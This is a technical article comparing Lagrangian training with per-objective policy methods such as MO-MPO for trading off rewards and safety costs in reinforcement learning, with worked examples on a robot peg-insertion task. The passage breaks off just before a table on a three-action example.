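# Trading off several rewards and safety constraints in policy optimisation: separate policies per objective compared with Lagrangian training

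## What problem do these methods solve, and what do they have in common?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. The standard theory assumes a single reward, but many practical tasks have several, some with safety limits attached, and the designer has to decide how the agent should trade them off. One family of methods, Lagrangian training, combines the rewards and costs into one weighted sum and adjusts the weights during training. A second family works out a separate improved version of the agent's behaviour for each reward or cost, then trains a single controller to imitate all of these versions.

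In *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained a Sawyer robot arm to push a cylindrical peg into a hole without straining its wrist. The peg starts somewhere in a cube 8 centimetres on a side, and the arm has 600 control steps, or half a minute, to insert it. The insertion reward has no unit. It gives up to 0.2 per step for approaching the opening and up to 1 for a peg at the bottom of the hole. The force penalty is the sum of the absolute forces along three axes, in newtons, measured by a sensor on the wrist. To protect the hardware, the episode ends if the force exceeds 15 newtons on either horizontal axis or 5 on the vertical one. When all three forces are just under these limits, the penalty is nearly 35 per step, while the insertion reward is at most 1.

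Adding the insertion reward and the force penalty requires deciding how much force to accept for a given amount of insertion, and nobody has a ready answer. One setting that Abdolmaleki and colleagues tried for a summed reward put a weight of 0.95 on insertion and 0.05 on force. With those weights, a step at the force cut-offs would lose 1.75 points while a fully inserted peg earns 0.95, so the force penalty can outweigh the task reward despite its much smaller weight. Recording the force in millinewtons would change the trade-off, even with the same weights.

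### Policies, returns and fronts

A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. An objective is one reward or one safety cost, scored separately from the others. The return for objective k is its total reward over an episode, with later steps counting for less: a reward t steps ahead carries the weight γ^t, where the discount γ is a number just below 1, often 0.99. J_k(π) stands for the expected return under policy π. For single decisions the useful quantity is the action value,

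Q_k(s,a) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t r_k(s_t, a_t) ], starting from s_0 = s and a_0 = a,

which is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. The true values are unknown in any realistic task, so a neural network, the critic, estimates them from recorded experience.

Methods in both families commonly limit how far a policy may change at once. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which for two policies q and π in a state s is

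KL(q‖π) = Σ_a q(a|s) log[ q(a|s) / π(a|s) ].

The KL divergence between two policies is zero when they are identical and grows as they become more different. If a policy that picks between two actions at 50/50 moves to 57/43, the divergence is about 0.01, and if it moves to 72/28, the divergence is about 0.1. The divergence also depends on the order of the arguments. For example, KL(90/10 ‖ 50/50) is 0.37, while KL(50/50 ‖ 90/10) is 0.51.

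With several objectives there is usually no single best policy. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that nothing dominates, so that along it no objective can improve without another getting worse. To compare two methods, researchers often train many policies with each and compute the hypervolume of the results:

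The hypervolume HV(Π, r) is the volume of all points x that satisfy r ≤ x ≤ J(π) in every coordinate for at least one policy π in the set Π.

Here r is a reference point worse than every policy in the set, and costs enter as negative numbers. Suppose r has a task reward of 0 and a cost of 20. A policy with reward 0.5 and cost 5 covers an area of 0.5 × 15 = 7.5. Another with reward 0.8 and cost 12 covers 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. These areas overlap by 4, so the combined score is 7.5 + 6.4 − 4 = 9.9. The score's units are the product of the objectives' units, and it is meaningful only when compared with another score for the same task and reference point. A method can also raise its score with extreme policies that no designer would use.

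### Preferences and constraints

A preference, such as "care more about insertion than about wrist force", ranks the objectives without setting a level for either. A constraint, such as "keep the expected force cost below d", sets a limit, and every policy below that limit satisfies it equally well.

The standard way to formalise a constraint is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, actions, transition probabilities, reward and discount; the constrained version adds one or more costs c_k, each with a threshold d_k. The problem, which Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write out for a single cost, is then to

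maximise J_r(π) subject to J_k(π) ≤ d_k for every cost k,

where J_r is the expected return of the task reward and J_k(π) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t c_k(s_t, a_t) ]. Recent work on safe reinforcement learning, such as *SGPC* (2026), still starts from this formulation.

The threshold d limits the discounted total cost of an episode, averaged over episodes, rather than individual sensor readings. A designer who will tolerate an average of 3 newtons per step therefore has to set d to about 300, given γ = 0.99 and a 600-step episode. Because the limit is on an average, a policy with zero cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 1,000 in the tenth satisfies it, with an expected cost of 100. For this reason *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) warns that the formulation gives only statistical guarantees of safety. *Towards Probabilistically Safe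 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a stricter constraint alongside this one, requiring the agent to stay inside a safe set for the whole episode with at least a given probability. A well-chosen cost can make the expected-cost constraint imply the stricter one, but the two are not equivalent. The Sawyer arm's 15-newton cut-off differs from both because it acts on every reading, whatever the policy has learned.

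Whether to specify a preference or a limit depends on what the designer knows. Abdolmaleki and colleagues favour preferences because limits are often hard to guess in advance, such as how much actuator effort a robot will need for a task. If the limit d is too low, no useful policy satisfies it, and if it is too high, the constraint has no effect. This argument is much weaker when a hardware rating or regulation sets the limit. A preference is then less suitable because it doesn't ensure that the final policy will stay within the limit.

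A preference between objectives can also be used to meet a constraint. In *A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework*, Huang, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2022) treat the reward and the costs as separate objectives, and their method learns during training which preference between them meets the limits. Lagrangian training is one instance of this method.

### The shared update: reweight, then fit

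The common ground between these methods is easiest to see with a single objective, in maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO). Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018) introduced this algorithm for continuous control in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*. Many Lagrangian methods use other optimisers, but either approach can be built on MPO, so researchers can compare the two while holding everything else fixed.

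An update begins with the current policy, π_old, and a critic. The algorithm draws a batch of states from stored experience and samples some actions from π_old in each (15 per state for the Sawyer arm). The critic scores every sampled action. The algorithm then looks for new probabilities q for those actions that

maximise the average of E_q[Q(s,a)] subject to an average KL(q‖π_old) ≤ ε.

This problem has an exact solution. Attach a multiplier η to the KL limit, set the derivative with respect to q to zero, and the result is that Q(s,a) − η log[q(a|s)/π_old(a|s)] must be the same for every action in a state. Rearranged, that gives

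q(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/η).

Actions with higher values gain probability and the rest lose it. The number η is the temperature: a high one leaves the policy nearly as it was, and a low one piles the probability onto the best-scoring actions. The designer does not choose η. It follows from the radius ε, as the value that minimises

g(η) = ηε + η · average over states of log( average over sampled actions of exp(Q(s,a)/η) ),

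a convex function of one variable. In practice a few steps of gradient descent per batch are enough to track the minimum.

Suppose the arm can approach the hole slowly or fast, the current policy does each half the time, and the critic's value estimate is 2 points higher for the slow approach. With ε = 0.1, q shifts to about 72/28 in favour of slow, and η is about 2.1. If all rewards are multiplied by ten, η rises to about 21 and q stays the same. This is why Abdolmaleki and colleagues set a radius instead of subtracting a KL penalty from the reward. The relative scale of rewards and divergences is arbitrary, so a penalty weight is hard to choose. Their experiments partly support this. A variant that replaced the tuned KL limit with a hand-set bonus for randomness did well only when they adjusted the bonus to the task, whereas MPO used the same optimisation settings across the benchmark.

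The result, q, is only a table of weights on sampled actions. It gives no action for a state outside the batch, so it cannot run a robot. The second half of the update therefore trains a neural network policy π_θ to reproduce it:

maximise the average of Σ_a q(a|s) log π_θ(a|s) subject to an average KL(π_old‖π_θ) ≤ δ.

This is ordinary supervised learning with weighted examples. The limit δ guards against overfitting to a handful of samples and against errors in the critic's scores for them. Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018) point out in *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* that tightening ε would not have the same effect, because ε bounds only the weights on the sampled actions. The network can still drift anywhere in the action space, including regions with no samples.

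The two limits can differ greatly. In the default settings for Abdolmaleki and colleagues' 2020 experiments, ε is 0.1, while the limit on the network is 0.001 for the mean of its action distribution and 0.00001 for the spread. In the two-speed example, an ε of 0.1 puts q at 72/28, but a limit of 0.001 lets the network move only to about 52/48 before the next round.

### Why the split is called variational

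The name comes from statistics. Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace the question of which actions maximise reward with another: assuming the agent succeeded, which actions did it most likely take? They model success as an event whose probability rises exponentially with the return. The log-probability of success is hard to maximise directly, but any auxiliary distribution q gives a lower bound on it:

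log p(success) ≥ E_q[return]/η − KL(q‖π),

where the divergence runs over whole trajectories. Statisticians call such a q a variational distribution, and "variational policy" is accordingly another name for the improved policy. Expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure, raises the bound in two alternating moves. The E-step changes q and holds π fixed, which is the reweighting. The M-step changes π and holds q fixed, which is the fitting. The textbook account in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) follows the same lines, and *FLAG* (2026) applies the two steps to a newer class of policies.

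Abdolmaleki and colleagues also used the derivation to prove that the bound never falls from one iteration to the next, for a version of the method with a fixed temperature, exact action values and small enough fitting steps. Real systems estimate action values with a learned critic, so for them the proof is a reason to expect steady progress but not a guarantee.

Lagrangian training sums the objectives' action values, weighting each cost by a multiplier λ_k, and computes one improved policy q from the sum. Separate-policy methods compute an improved policy q_k for each objective and combine them only in the fitting step, by training one network to imitate them all. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for a fixed set of weights, both approaches maximise the same weighted log-likelihood. They differ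 only in whether the bound on that likelihood contains a single q or one for each objective.

### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

The constraint threshold d_k is the largest expected value of cost k that the finished policy may incur, in the units of that cost. The KL radius ε_k limits how far the improved policy for objective k may move from the current policy in one update. The update limit δ is the furthest the fitted network may move in one update, regardless of the radii. Neither ε_k nor δ has a unit, and papers call both the size of a trust region.

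Only d_k is a safety limit. A policy can stay within ε_k and δ at every update and still end up far above d_k, because small steps add up over thousands of updates.

The notation in the literature makes this harder than it should be:

| Work | Constraint threshold (d_k) | KL radius (ε_k) | Update limit (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) | d_i | no separate q | δ |
| Abdolmaleki and colleagues, *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* | none | ε | ε |
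| Abdolmaleki and colleagues, *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* | none | ε | ε_π |
| Abdolmaleki and colleagues, *A Distributional View* | none | ε_k | β |
| Liu and colleagues | ε_1 | ε_2 | ε |

The bottom row is the most confusing, because one Greek letter with different subscripts stands for a safety limit and two step sizes. Notation still varies in newer papers. For example, *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps δ for the trust region, while in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* δ is the permitted probability of leaving the safe set. The presence of a Lagrange multiplier doesn't identify a method's family either. The temperature η is the multiplier on a KL limit, and MPO uses another multiplier to enforce δ, but neither relates to a safety cost.

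The update limit does bear on safety indirectly. *Constrained Policy Optimization*, an early deep-learning method for constrained problems, comes with a bound on how far one update can overshoot a threshold:

J_k(π_new) ≤ d_k + √(2δ) · γ · A_k / (1 − γ)²,

where A_k is the new policy's expected cost advantage (how much worse its actions are for cost k than the old policy's average) in the state where that is largest. A smaller δ tightens the bound, but only by its square root, and the bound is loose to begin with. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 the permitted overshoot is about 1,400 times A_k.

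## How does Lagrangian training turn safety limits into one changing reward?

Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms maximise a single reward, so they cannot directly enforce the limits J_k(π) ≤ d_k of the constrained problem. Lagrangian training, also known as Lagrangian relaxation, subtracts a weighted penalty for each cost from the reward and adjusts the weights until the limits hold.

### From a limit to a price

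Attach a multiplier λ_k ≥ 0 to each cost and define the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − Σ_k λ_k (J_k(π) − d_k).

Take a fixed policy and look for the multipliers that make L smallest. If the policy exceeds some limit, raising that λ_k drives L towards minus infinity. If it meets every limit, L can't fall below J_r(π), which is its value at λ = 0. Maximising this worst case over policies therefore gives back the original problem:

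max_π min_{λ≥0} L(π, λ) = the best return within the limits.

Lagrangian training swaps the order and works on

min_{λ≥0} max_π L(π, λ).

The inner step is now ordinary reinforcement learning. With λ fixed, the terms λ_k d_k are constants, and what remains is the expected return of the single reward

r_λ(s,a) = r(s,a) − Σ_k λ_k c_k(s,a).

The outer step is also easy, at least on paper. For any one policy, L is linear in λ, so its maximum over policies is a convex function of λ, with only as many variables as there are limits. The slope of that function in λ_k is d_k − J_k(π), measured at the policy that currently maximises L. Moving downhill means raising λ_k when cost k is over its threshold and lowering it otherwise. A full round of training looks like this:

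1. Run the current policy and record the reward and every cost separately.
2. Estimate each expected cost Ĵ_k, from the recorded episodes or from a cost critic.
3. Improve the policy on r − Σ_k λ_k c_k with any standard algorithm.
4. Set λ_k ← max(0, λ_k + α(Ĵ_k − d_k)), where α is a step size.

The maximum in step 4 stops a multiplier from going negative, which would pay the agent to incur costs.

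*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) analyses a version in which step 3 trains the policy almost to convergence before each change of λ. This takes a lot of computation, so most implementations take only a few policy steps per round and keep α small, which leaves the reward nearly constant while the policy adapts. The convergence proofs rely on the policy adapting faster than λ changes. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that when λ changes slowly, the agent may go through many policies that break the limits before the penalty takes full effect.

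A multiplier is measured in reward per unit of cost. Recording the Sawyer arm's wrist force in millinewtons instead of newtons would multiply both the cost and its threshold by 1,000. The multiplier that meets the limit would then be 1,000 times smaller and, unlike with fixed weights, the resulting policy would be the same. But the step size α would have to be a million times smaller to reproduce the same training run. Large multipliers are also a problem because they make the policy's gradient steps large. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the whole objective by 1 + λ, which gives the reward a weight of 1/(1+λ) and the cost a weight of λ/(1+λ).

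### An illustration with two policies

Suppose an agent has only two policies to choose from, and the cost limit is 5. Policy A has a task return of 10 and a cost of 8. Policy B has a task return of 6 and a cost of 2.

At multiplier λ, A's summed reward is 10 − 8λ and B's is 6 − 2λ. The two are equal at λ = 2/3, with A scoring higher below that value and B above it. An agent that flips a coin before each episode to choose between A and B earns 8 on average at an expected cost of exactly 5, which is the best result the limit permits. But training on the summed reward doesn't favour the coin flip, because it ties with both pure policies at λ = 2/3 and scores worse than one of them at every other λ.

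With λ starting at 0 and α = 0.1, training goes as follows:

| Round | λ | Score of A | Score of B | Policy chosen | Cost | Average cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 | A | 8 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 7.6 | 5.4 | A | 8 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 4.8 | A | 8 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 4.2 | B | 2 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 4.8 | A | 8 | 6.8 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 4.2 | B | 2 | 6.0 |

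From round 3 on, the policies alternate indefinitely. Policy A exceeds the cost limit, and policy B gives up return by staying three units below it. After 100 rounds, the average return is 8.04 and the average cost is 5.06, very close to the optimum, but no single round comes near either figure. Stopping after round 99 gives a policy that costs 8, and stopping after round 100 gives one that costs 2. A smaller α doesn't stop the alternation. With α = 0.01, λ stays closer to 2/3, but the first switch to B comes only after 23 rounds of A.

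The averages work out well because of the update rule itself. Each round adds α(Ĵ − d) to the multiplier, and the floor at zero can only push it higher, so after K rounds from λ = 0

average excess over the limit ≤ λ / (αK).

If λ stays bounded, the right-hand side shrinks to zero as K grows. The argument doesn't cover the policy of any particular round. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove a general version in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. If some policy keeps every average cost strictly below its limit, the long-run average costs meet the limits with probability one, and the average reward is within αB²/2 of the best possible, where B bounds how far a single step's cost can lie from its limit. They stress that the theorem doesn't justify stopping at some round and keeping that round's policy.

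One remedy is to save every policy and draw one at random before each episode. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider storing them all impractical for neural networks. Averaging the networks' parameters doesn't solve this, because the averaged network may not behave like a mixture of the policies. Drawing policies at random would also meet the limit only on average, and half the episodes in the illustration would still have a cost of 8.

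Whether this problem occurs depends on the available policies. If we add a policy C with a return of 9 and a cost of exactly 5, it beats both A and B for every λ between 1/3 and 1. Training would reach λ = 0.6, pick C, and stay there because C's cost does not exceed the limit. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that the policies approach the optimum when only one policy maximises the Lagrangian at the best multiplier.

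### What the duality results establish

Swapping the order of max and min can change the resulting value, and the difference is called the duality gap. In the illustration, the maximum of L over the policies is the larger of 10 − 3λ and 6 + 3λ. This maximum is lowest at λ = 2/3, where it equals 8. If the agent can only run A or only B, the best return within the limit is 6, so the gap is 2. If it can mix them, the best return within the limit is 8, so the gap is zero.

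Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning in general, under three assumptions. First, rewards and costs are bounded. Second, some policy satisfies every limit strictly (Slater's condition). If the limit in the illustration were 1, neither policy would comply and λ would rise without end. Third, the agent can use any policy, including random ones.

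The result isn't obvious, because returns aren't concave functions of a policy's action probabilities. The proof describes a policy by its occupancy measure instead, the discounted share of time it spends taking each action in each state:

ρ(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

Every return and cost is linear in the occupancy measure ρ, and the set of achievable occupancy measures is convex. So for any weighted average of two policies' returns and costs, there is a policy that achieves it. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the limits, and a standard theorem then rules out a duality gap.

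A neural network can't represent every policy. If it can match any policy to within ε, adding up the differences in action probabilities in the worst state, Paternain and colleagues bound the loss by

(B_0 + B Σ_k λ_k) · ε / (1−γ),

where B_0 and B bound the reward and the costs per step and the λ_k belong to a slightly tightened version of the problem. With B_0 = B = 1, multipliers that sum to 2, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 3, on a task whose maximum return is 100. They also concede that most networks in use fall short of the assumption, since such networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a single bell-shaped distribution. Such a policy can't put half its probability on a slow approach and half on a fast one.

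In the paper's small experiment, an agent crosses a grid by one of two bridges. The unsafe bridge offers the shorter route, but the agent must avoid it with 99% probability. When an exact shortest-path solver performed the inner maximisation, the gap effectively vanished. With a single policy-gradient step per round, the gap shrank more slowly and settled near zero. Coarser policies, which had to act the same way across groups of cells, left larger gaps, and the agent with the coarsest policy couldn't learn the task.

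The zero gap also depends on fixed transition probabilities. In robust reinforcement learning, the agent must meet its limit under the worst of several possible models of the environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a case in this setting where the gap is above zero. There too, the preferred policy switches at a critical multiplier. The gap closes when only one model is possible.

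Even a zero gap guarantees only the optimal value, and the best multiplier may give no information about which policy attains it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show this with a three-location monitoring task. From the hub R0, the agent must move to R1 or R2. From R1 or R2, it can stay or return to the hub. It must spend at least a third of its time at R1 and at least a third at R2, and otherwise as much time as possible at the hub. Each minimum is equivalent to a cost limit; for example, time away from R1 may not exceed two thirds. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the task exactly.

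No fixed weights lead to that solution. Suppose a step at the hub is worth 1, a step at R1 is worth λ_1 and a step at R2 is worth λ_2. If both multipliers are below 1, the best policy returns to the hub at every chance and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for R1 and R2. If λ_1 is above 1 and larger than λ_2, the best policy stays at R1 forever. The only remaining candidate is λ_1 = λ_2 = 1, but then every location is worth the same and every policy is optimal, including the correct one, so knowing these weights would not help a designer identify it.

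They argue that such cases are common. A problem with a single reward always has an optimal policy that never randomises, while a constrained problem often requires randomising. Whenever randomising is required, several policies must tie at the best multiplier.

The remedy is to make λ an input to the policy. During training, the agent learns good behaviour for a range of multipliers. Step 4 of the algorithm keeps running after deployment, so the agent switches behaviour as its record of past costs changes. In a larger version of the task, the agent had to occupy four regions for at least 20, 15, 10 and 5% of the time. All 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met every requirement. However, costs must be measured during operation, and the resulting policy alternates between behaviours by design.

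Other methods give the policy the remaining safety budget as input instead of the multiplier. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method of this kind, in which the reward becomes minus infinity as soon as the agent has used up its budget. The paper replaces this infinite penalty with a bounded one so that regret and total violation are provably limited.

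### Keeping the critic up to date

Each change of λ changes the reward, and so the values a critic should predict. Suppose a single critic learned the summed reward in round 3 of the illustration, when λ was 0.6. It predicts 5.2 for A and 4.8 for B. One update later, λ is 0.9 and the correct values are 2.8 for A and 4.2 for B. Until the critic learns the new values, it still ranks A first, so the agent keeps breaking the limit and λ keeps rising. Summed rewards stored with past experience go out of date in the same way.

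The cure is to train one critic for the task reward and one for each cost, and to add them up only when the policy needs a score:

Q_λ(s,a) = Q_r(s,a) − Σ_k λ_k Q_k(s,a).

For a given policy this identity is exact, because expectations add. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) notes that what each critic predicts then doesn't depend on the weights, so a designer can change them without retraining. In the illustration, the separate critics estimate 10 and 8 for A, and 6 and 2 for B, whatever λ is, so the new ranking is available as soon as λ changes. Separate critics therefore solve the problem of the changing reward without separate policies, though they still have to track the policy as it changes, and a large λ magnifies any error in the cost critic. A method with one policy per objective normally has one critic per objective as well,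 so some of its advantage over Lagrangian training may come from the critics alone. An ablation described with the control experiments measures how much.

Using separate critics can itself introduce an error. In Q-learning, a standard way of training critics, the target for an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. With several critics, the best next action can differ between objectives. If each target uses the best action for its own objective, the critics are trained as if every objective could determine the agent's future actions at once. Abdolmaleki and colleagues cite a 2003 proof by Russell and Zimdars that such critics overestimate values, an error known as the illusion of control.

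Suppose that λ = 0.2 and that at the next step the arm can either push, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 3, or wait, for a reward and cost of 0. If the reward critic's target is based on pushing and the cost critic's on waiting, they use a reward of 1 and a cost of 0. Combining them gives the next step a value of 1, although pushing is worth only 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4 and waiting is worth 0. Both errors are optimistic, but the cost critic's is more serious for safety because the multiplier will settle too low if step 2 of the algorithm takes its cost estimate from that critic.

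To fix this, all critics use the same next action, the one the agent would actually take. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) uses the action with the highest summed value, and notes that the behaviour is then equivalent to training on the summed reward. In the example, both targets then assume a push, and the total is 0.4. Abdolmaleki and colleagues compute every critic's target under the current policy, which has the same effect.

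### Steadier multipliers

Up-to-date critics don't stop the swings between breaking the limit and underusing it. Stooke and colleagues explain these swings with control theory. The multiplier is α times the running sum of past excesses, which engineers call integral control. It rises fastest when the cost is furthest above the limit and peaks only when the cost has come back down to the limit. The penalty is then at its strongest, so the cost keeps falling. The multiplier and the cost are a quarter of a cycle apart, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

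The two-policy illustration reduces to a textbook oscillator if the policy changes gradually. Let p be the probability of running A, so that the return is 6 + 4p and the cost 2 + 6p. Gradient steps on the Lagrangian give dp/dt = 4 − 6λ and dλ/dt = α(6p − 3), which combine into

d²p/dt² = −36α (p − ½).

This behaves like a spring without friction, so p oscillates around one half forever. In practice, the policy also takes time to relearn. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained the monitoring task with simultaneous gradient steps, the multiplier crossed its critical value after about 382,000 rounds, but the policy did not switch until about round 390,000.

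PID control, the workhorse of industrial regulation, adds two terms to the integral. With g for the current excess Ĵ − d, the multiplier becomes

λ = max(0, K_P g + K_I Σ g + K_D Δg).

The proportional term K_P g depends on the current excess and falls to zero when the cost returns to the limit. The derivative term K_D Δg depends on the trend, so λ can rise before the cost reaches the limit, though Stooke and colleagues warn that this term may cause instability. In the spring equation, a proportional term of strength β adds −36β dp/dt, which acts as friction, so the swings die out and p settles at one half, the optimal mixture. This works only if the policy can represent the mixture and moves towards it gradually. An agent that jumps to the best policy for each λ will keep alternating under any update rule.

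On a simulated walking robot with a cost limit of 200, Stooke and colleagues show that the plain method oscillates throughout training and that the PID version damps the oscillations. They report the best results at the time on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robots that have to reach goals among hazards. Later evidence for PID is weaker. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and plain multipliers, even after considerable tuning. On its Car Goal task, the average safety cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, but the worst 1% of episodes cost at least 83 with PID and 64 without. An agent trained with no limit averaged 19.9. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 comparison by Spoor and colleagues and report that PID frequently fails to beat the plain update.

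Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, borrow a different tool, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). In place of the fixed threshold they use a moving target m(t), which starts at the policy's current cost and falls smoothly to d. They also add an observer, a running estimate of how the cost is changing for reasons the controller hasn't accounted for. With e for the excess over the moving target, the multiplier is

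λ = (k_p + ωk_d) e + (k_d + ω) de/dt + ωk_p ∫e dt − d²m/dt²,

where k_p and k_d are gains and ω is the speed of the observer. Once the target has settled at d, this is a PID rule with its three gains tied to k_p, k_d and ω. What it adds in practice is the gradual tightening, together with a formula that computes a safe minimum for ω from recent cost changes.

They tested the rule with four standard learning algorithms on two simulated driving tasks. The figures are the percentage of training during which the cost was over the limit:

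| Task | Algorithm | Plain multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarPush | PPO | 68 | 62 | 42 |
| CarPush | TRPO | 55 | 45 | 29 |
| CarPush | DDPG | 66 | 52 | 47 |
| CarPush | TD3 | 81 | 70 | 41 |
| RacecarGoal | PPO | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| RacecarGoal | TRPO | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| RacecarGoal | DDPG | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| RacecarGoal | TD3 | 75 | 73 | 71 |

ADRC has the lowest figure in every row, and its advantage over PID ranges from 3 to 42%. For PPO on RacecarGoal, the spread between runs was over 20 percentage points for both methods. The abstract's larger claims, of up to 74% fewer violations, 89% smaller violations and 67% lower cost, match a single comparison with PID, at the best of three values of k_p for PPO on RacecarGoal. ADRC violated the limit for 20% of training at that value and 70% at the worst value, compared with 79% for PID, so it still needs tuning. Both parts of ADRC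 contribute. At an intermediate setting, removing the moving target raised the violation rate from 33% to 65%, and removing the observer gain raised it to 54%. The gains also lasted beyond training on a swimming task, where the finished PPO policy broke the limit 14% of the time instead of 28%, with almost the same reward.

Augmented Lagrangians change the policy's objective as well as the multiplier. For a single cost, the policy now maximises

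J_r − [ max(0, λ + ρg)² − λ² ] / (2ρ),

and the multiplier update becomes λ ← max(0, λ + ρg). As long as λ + ρg is positive, the objective is the ordinary Lagrangian minus ρg²/2, a penalty on the squared distance from the limit. The penalty responds to an excess immediately, while λ is still catching up. It can also break ties. At λ = 2/3 the ordinary Lagrangian is 8 for A, for B and for every mixture of them. With ρ = 0.2, the augmented one is 7.1 for A and for B but still 8 for the even mix, which becomes the unique optimum.

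The squared term depends on the average cost over episodes, so it can't simply be added to the reward for each step. Zhang, Yang and colleagues apply it state by state, replacing the episode-wide limit with a limit on the predicted future cost from every state. Each state then needs its own multiplier λ(s), so a neural network outputs the multipliers. Training this network by plain gradient steps makes the oscillation worse, because correcting the multiplier for one state also changes those for nearby states. They instead compute the target max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)), where F(s) is the predicted cost from state s, and fit the network to it by regression once every 200 policy steps.

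This version oscillated less than a multiplier network trained by gradient steps in their learning curves for eight simulated tasks, with five runs each. It also combined high returns with low costs. PID and an augmented Lagrangian with a single multiplier also reduced the oscillations, but often lowered the return. The convergence proof assumes that the return is concave and the predicted cost convex in the policy, which doesn't hold for reinforcement learning in general. Paternain and colleagues avoided that assumption by using occupancy measures, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues consider this approach very difficult when there are infinitely many limits.

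In *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) apply the penalty to each action's predicted cost, so an action over the limit loses score even if the policy's average cost is acceptable. They use a diffusion policy, which produces an action by refining random noise in steps and can represent several distinct good actions at once. The penalty can shift the policy, although they state that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. It changes an action's score unless the predicted cost is exactly at the limit, or is within the limit and λ is zero.

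Switching from the ordinary to the augmented Lagrangian while keeping the same diffusion policy steadied the multiplier and brought the cost under its limit much sooner. Adding the same penalty to soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm with a bell-shaped policy, did not consistently improve results. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the limited range of behaviour such a policy can express.

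## How does training with a separate improved policy for each objective work?

Lagrangian training gives each action a single score, the reward minus the weighted costs, whichever method it uses to stabilise the weights. Multi-objective MPO (MO-MPO), which Abdolmaleki and colleagues introduced in 2020 and used on the peg-in-hole task, scores actions separately for each objective and uses each set of scores to produce an improved policy. It then combines these policies rather than the scores. The policies are action probabilities, so they have no units. MO-MPO treats costs as negative rewards, and the basic algorithm has no thresholds d_k. The designer sets priorities with the KL radii ε_k, one for each objective.

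### One round of training

Two processes run side by side. Actors run the latest policy and save each step in a replay buffer, together with one reward per objective and the probability of the action they took. A learner draws on the buffer to train the networks. It also keeps frozen copies of the policy and the critics, which it refreshes every 200 steps by default and every 100 for the Sawyer arm. The frozen policy is π_old. Each step of the learner goes as follows:

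1. Draw L states from the buffer and sample M actions from π_old in each. The defaults are 512 states and 20 actions.
2. Score every sampled action for every objective. Q_k(i,j) is the value for objective k of action j in state i.
3. For each objective, take a gradient step on the temperature η_k.
4. For each objective, convert the values in each state into weights: q_k(i,j) = exp(Q_k(i,j)/η_k) / Σ_m exp(Q_k(i,m)/η_k).
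5. Take a gradient step on the policy network that increases Σ_k Σ_i Σ_j q_k(i,j) log π_θ(a_ij|s_i), while keeping the network within the update limit δ of π_old.
6. Train the critics on recorded experience.

The improved policy is q_k ∝ π_old exp(Q_k/η_k). Step 4 omits π_old because the actions are sampled from it, so an action that is twice as likely under π_old already appears twice as often among the samples.

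The scores in step 2 usually come from one critic per objective, but some objectives don't need a critic. When Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run while saving energy, the energy penalty was the size of the action vector, which the learner can compute exactly. The critics in step 6 learn from short recorded sequences, often produced by an older policy. The learner compares the saved action probabilities with those of π_old and gives less weight to the parts of a sequence that π_old would have been unlikely to produce.

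### A world with three actions

To show what goes wrong with a weighted sum, Abdolmaleki and colleagues use a task with one decision and two rewards. The agent goes left, up or right, and the episode ends. Going left pays 1 on the first reward and 4 on the second. For the other two actions, take (3, 3) for up and (4, 1) for right, which are illustrative values that lead to the same choices as in their experiment. The table gives the weighted sums, first with these rewards and then with the first reward multiplied by 20:

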